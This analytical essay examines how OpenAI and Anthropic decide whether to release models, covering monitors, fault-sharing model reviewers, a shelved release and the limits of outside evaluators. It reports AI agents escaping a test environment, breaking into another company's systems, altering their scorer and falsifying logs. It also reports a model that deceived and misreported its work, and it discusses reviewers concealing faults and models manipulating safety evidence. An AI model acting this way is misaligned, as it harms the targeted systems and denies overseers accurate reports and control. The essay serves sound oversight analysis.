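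The alarm concerned one run, but OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November post. People made the decision to go much further than the alarm required.

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring system on recorded activity from the July incident, in which its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what the system had to catch. The test also didn't measure how many false alarms the system raises on an ordinary day, which will affect how seriously staff take its alarms.

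OpenAI's framework includes a better test among its examples of evidence for a safeguard. It describes studies in which people with the relevant expertise reliably understood a monitor's warnings and acted on them before significant harm occurred. Ben Green asks government agencies for much the same evidence. But the framework offers these studies only as an illustration, so a release doesn't depend on them.

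A model could also object to the conclusions of a draft safety assessment, but neither company's decision procedure formally provides for such an objection. Anthropic's policy allows staff and trusted outsiders to comment on a Risk Report, and the two people who decide must receive those comments. No rule would require anyone to answer an objection from Claude or publish the exchange. The companies could easily add a rule that the assessment include the question put to the model, its full reply and the staff's response. Readers would need the question because "Is anything here wrong?" and "Please confirm that this is sound" invite different replies.

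### A reviewer with the same faults

A model that reviews its successor may share its faults, because the same company has probably trained both on similar data and towards the same idea of good behaviour. Anthropic, for example, shapes all its Claude models with a public document called a constitution. If that document overlooks some kind of harmful behaviour, the new model may behave that way and the reviewer may fail to flag it as harmful.

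In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the reviewer caught 80% of the flaws, and a plan with a clean report still had a 2.7% chance of a flaw. Now suppose the plans are model releases and the reviewer shares half of the released model's flaws. If it catches only 10% of the shared flaws and still catches 80% of the others, it catches 45% overall, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report rises to 7.1%. If a flawed release would be 20 times as bad for a company as a needless delay, the company should hold any model with more than a 4.8% chance of a flaw. It could then release a model after a clean report from the original reviewer, but not after one from the reviewer that shares the model's flaws.

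The company is unlikely to know which of these reviewers it has. It can plant known faults in a test model and see whether the reviewer finds them, but it can't test this way for faults that nobody at the company has thought of, which matter most. A reviewer built by a rival would probably share fewer of those faults, although rivals train on much of the same text and a company may not want to show them an unreleased model.

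This problem affects objections less than it does clean reports. If the reviewer points to a line in a transcript where the new model lied about its work, a person can read that line, whichever company trained the reviewer. Related models are therefore more useful for finding faults than for certifying that there are none.

A model might also tamper with the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, note that agents in OpenAI's July incident altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. A model reviewer that hid another model's faults would be harder to catch, because its report would look like any other clean report.

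Anthropic warns in its policy that models in heavy use inside AI companies could manipulate the evidence that people use to assess their safety. It recommends that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, the whole industry should hold that evidence to very high standards and carefully analyze whether AI systems have manipulated key findings. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations alone.

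Better tests would reduce the need to rely on anyone's opinion, but tests are becoming less decisive for some questions. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." An AI's comments on such questions would be hard to check, and at MIT Solve, GPT-4's written reasons influenced people most on matters of judgement.

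### The release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release after internal tests. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. It had also done worse in two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not identify.

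It also sometimes continued tasks without asking the user for permission, and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it gave up less often on difficult tasks. These results may be connected, because a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also ignore some that are meant to stop it. OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong and keep improving the underlying model.

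Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained to the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The press accounts don't identify who decided to shelve the release. Under the Preparedness Framework, it would be the chief executive or a delegate, who could have been Jain herself. In its November post, OpenAI wrote only that "we" hold back models that need more time.

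The accounts also leave out what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone disagreed, and how well the model needed to do to pass. It is unclear whether the framework's procedure applied, because the framework covers severe harm from a few dangerous capabilities, while a model that misreports its work could fail an ordinary product standard. It is also not public whether AI graders scored the tests. If they did, outsiders would want to know how many of the damaging transcripts a person had read.

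This secrecy matters less after a no-go than after a release that went wrong, because a model can't harm users who never received it. But a company that records and names decision owners only when something goes wrong will have trouble showing that those people made the decision beforehand. OpenAI could have published a short decision record with the two evaluations, the pass marks and the decision owner's name, so that others could compare it with the record for its next release.

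The decision shows that OpenAI's stop works at least some of the time. OpenAI used it on the eve of its annual developer conference, when announcing a new model would have been especially attractive. But as far as outsiders can tell, everyone who used it worked for OpenAI or sat on its Board.

### Outsiders who can look but not stop

Outsiders had little influence over how OpenAI classified the models behind the July incident. Tyler Johnson, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, and a lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, both thought a plain reading of OpenAI's framework put the models at the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). Critics could cite the company's rules, but they lacked the test results and couldn't make the company respond.

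Evaluators embedded in a company would at least have the test results. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These evaluators could examine a model while the company is still deciding whether to release it, and question the staff who ran the tests.

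Evaluators with access may still not understand what they see. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company grasped its significance only after an audit in July. An evaluator working in the same building might also have missed its significance, although someone without a deadline would have had more reason to ask about the traffic.

Neither commitment lets the evaluators stop a release. They can warn the company or the public, and a warning just before a launch could badly hurt a company that ignored it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the evaluators might have some real authority without any formal authority. But that depends on how much the company fears bad publicity, and a company racing a rival may decide to put up with a week of it.

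Anthropic's existing rules for outside review are even weaker on timing. Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of when the Board and the Trust receive it, and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the Board and the Trust consider the report, which would help when their approval is required.

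The policy also makes such a review compulsory only in special cases. One is when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar. A model meets it if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

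Unlike these voluntary pledges, Illinois's audit law, SB 315, creates a legal duty, which is harder to abandon when it becomes inconvenient. But an auditor mainly produces a report, and stopping a release based on that report takes someone with the legal power to act on it, such as a regulator or a court.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want evaluators to have that power by contract. Anthropic compares its plan with bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay and can escalate from a question to an order. They propose paying evaluators from a pooled industry fund and letting a supervisor halt a short, published list of actions, including the release of any model above a stated capability level. The arrangement could begin without a new law, since New York's banks once supervised one another by agreement. The supervisor would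 also have to be willing to use the power. Switzerland's regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

An outside supervisor who can stop a release should also have to explain her no-go decisions. If she has to answer only for the dangerous models she let through, she will learn to stop too many. An officer who has to justify only her overrides has a similarly skewed incentive.
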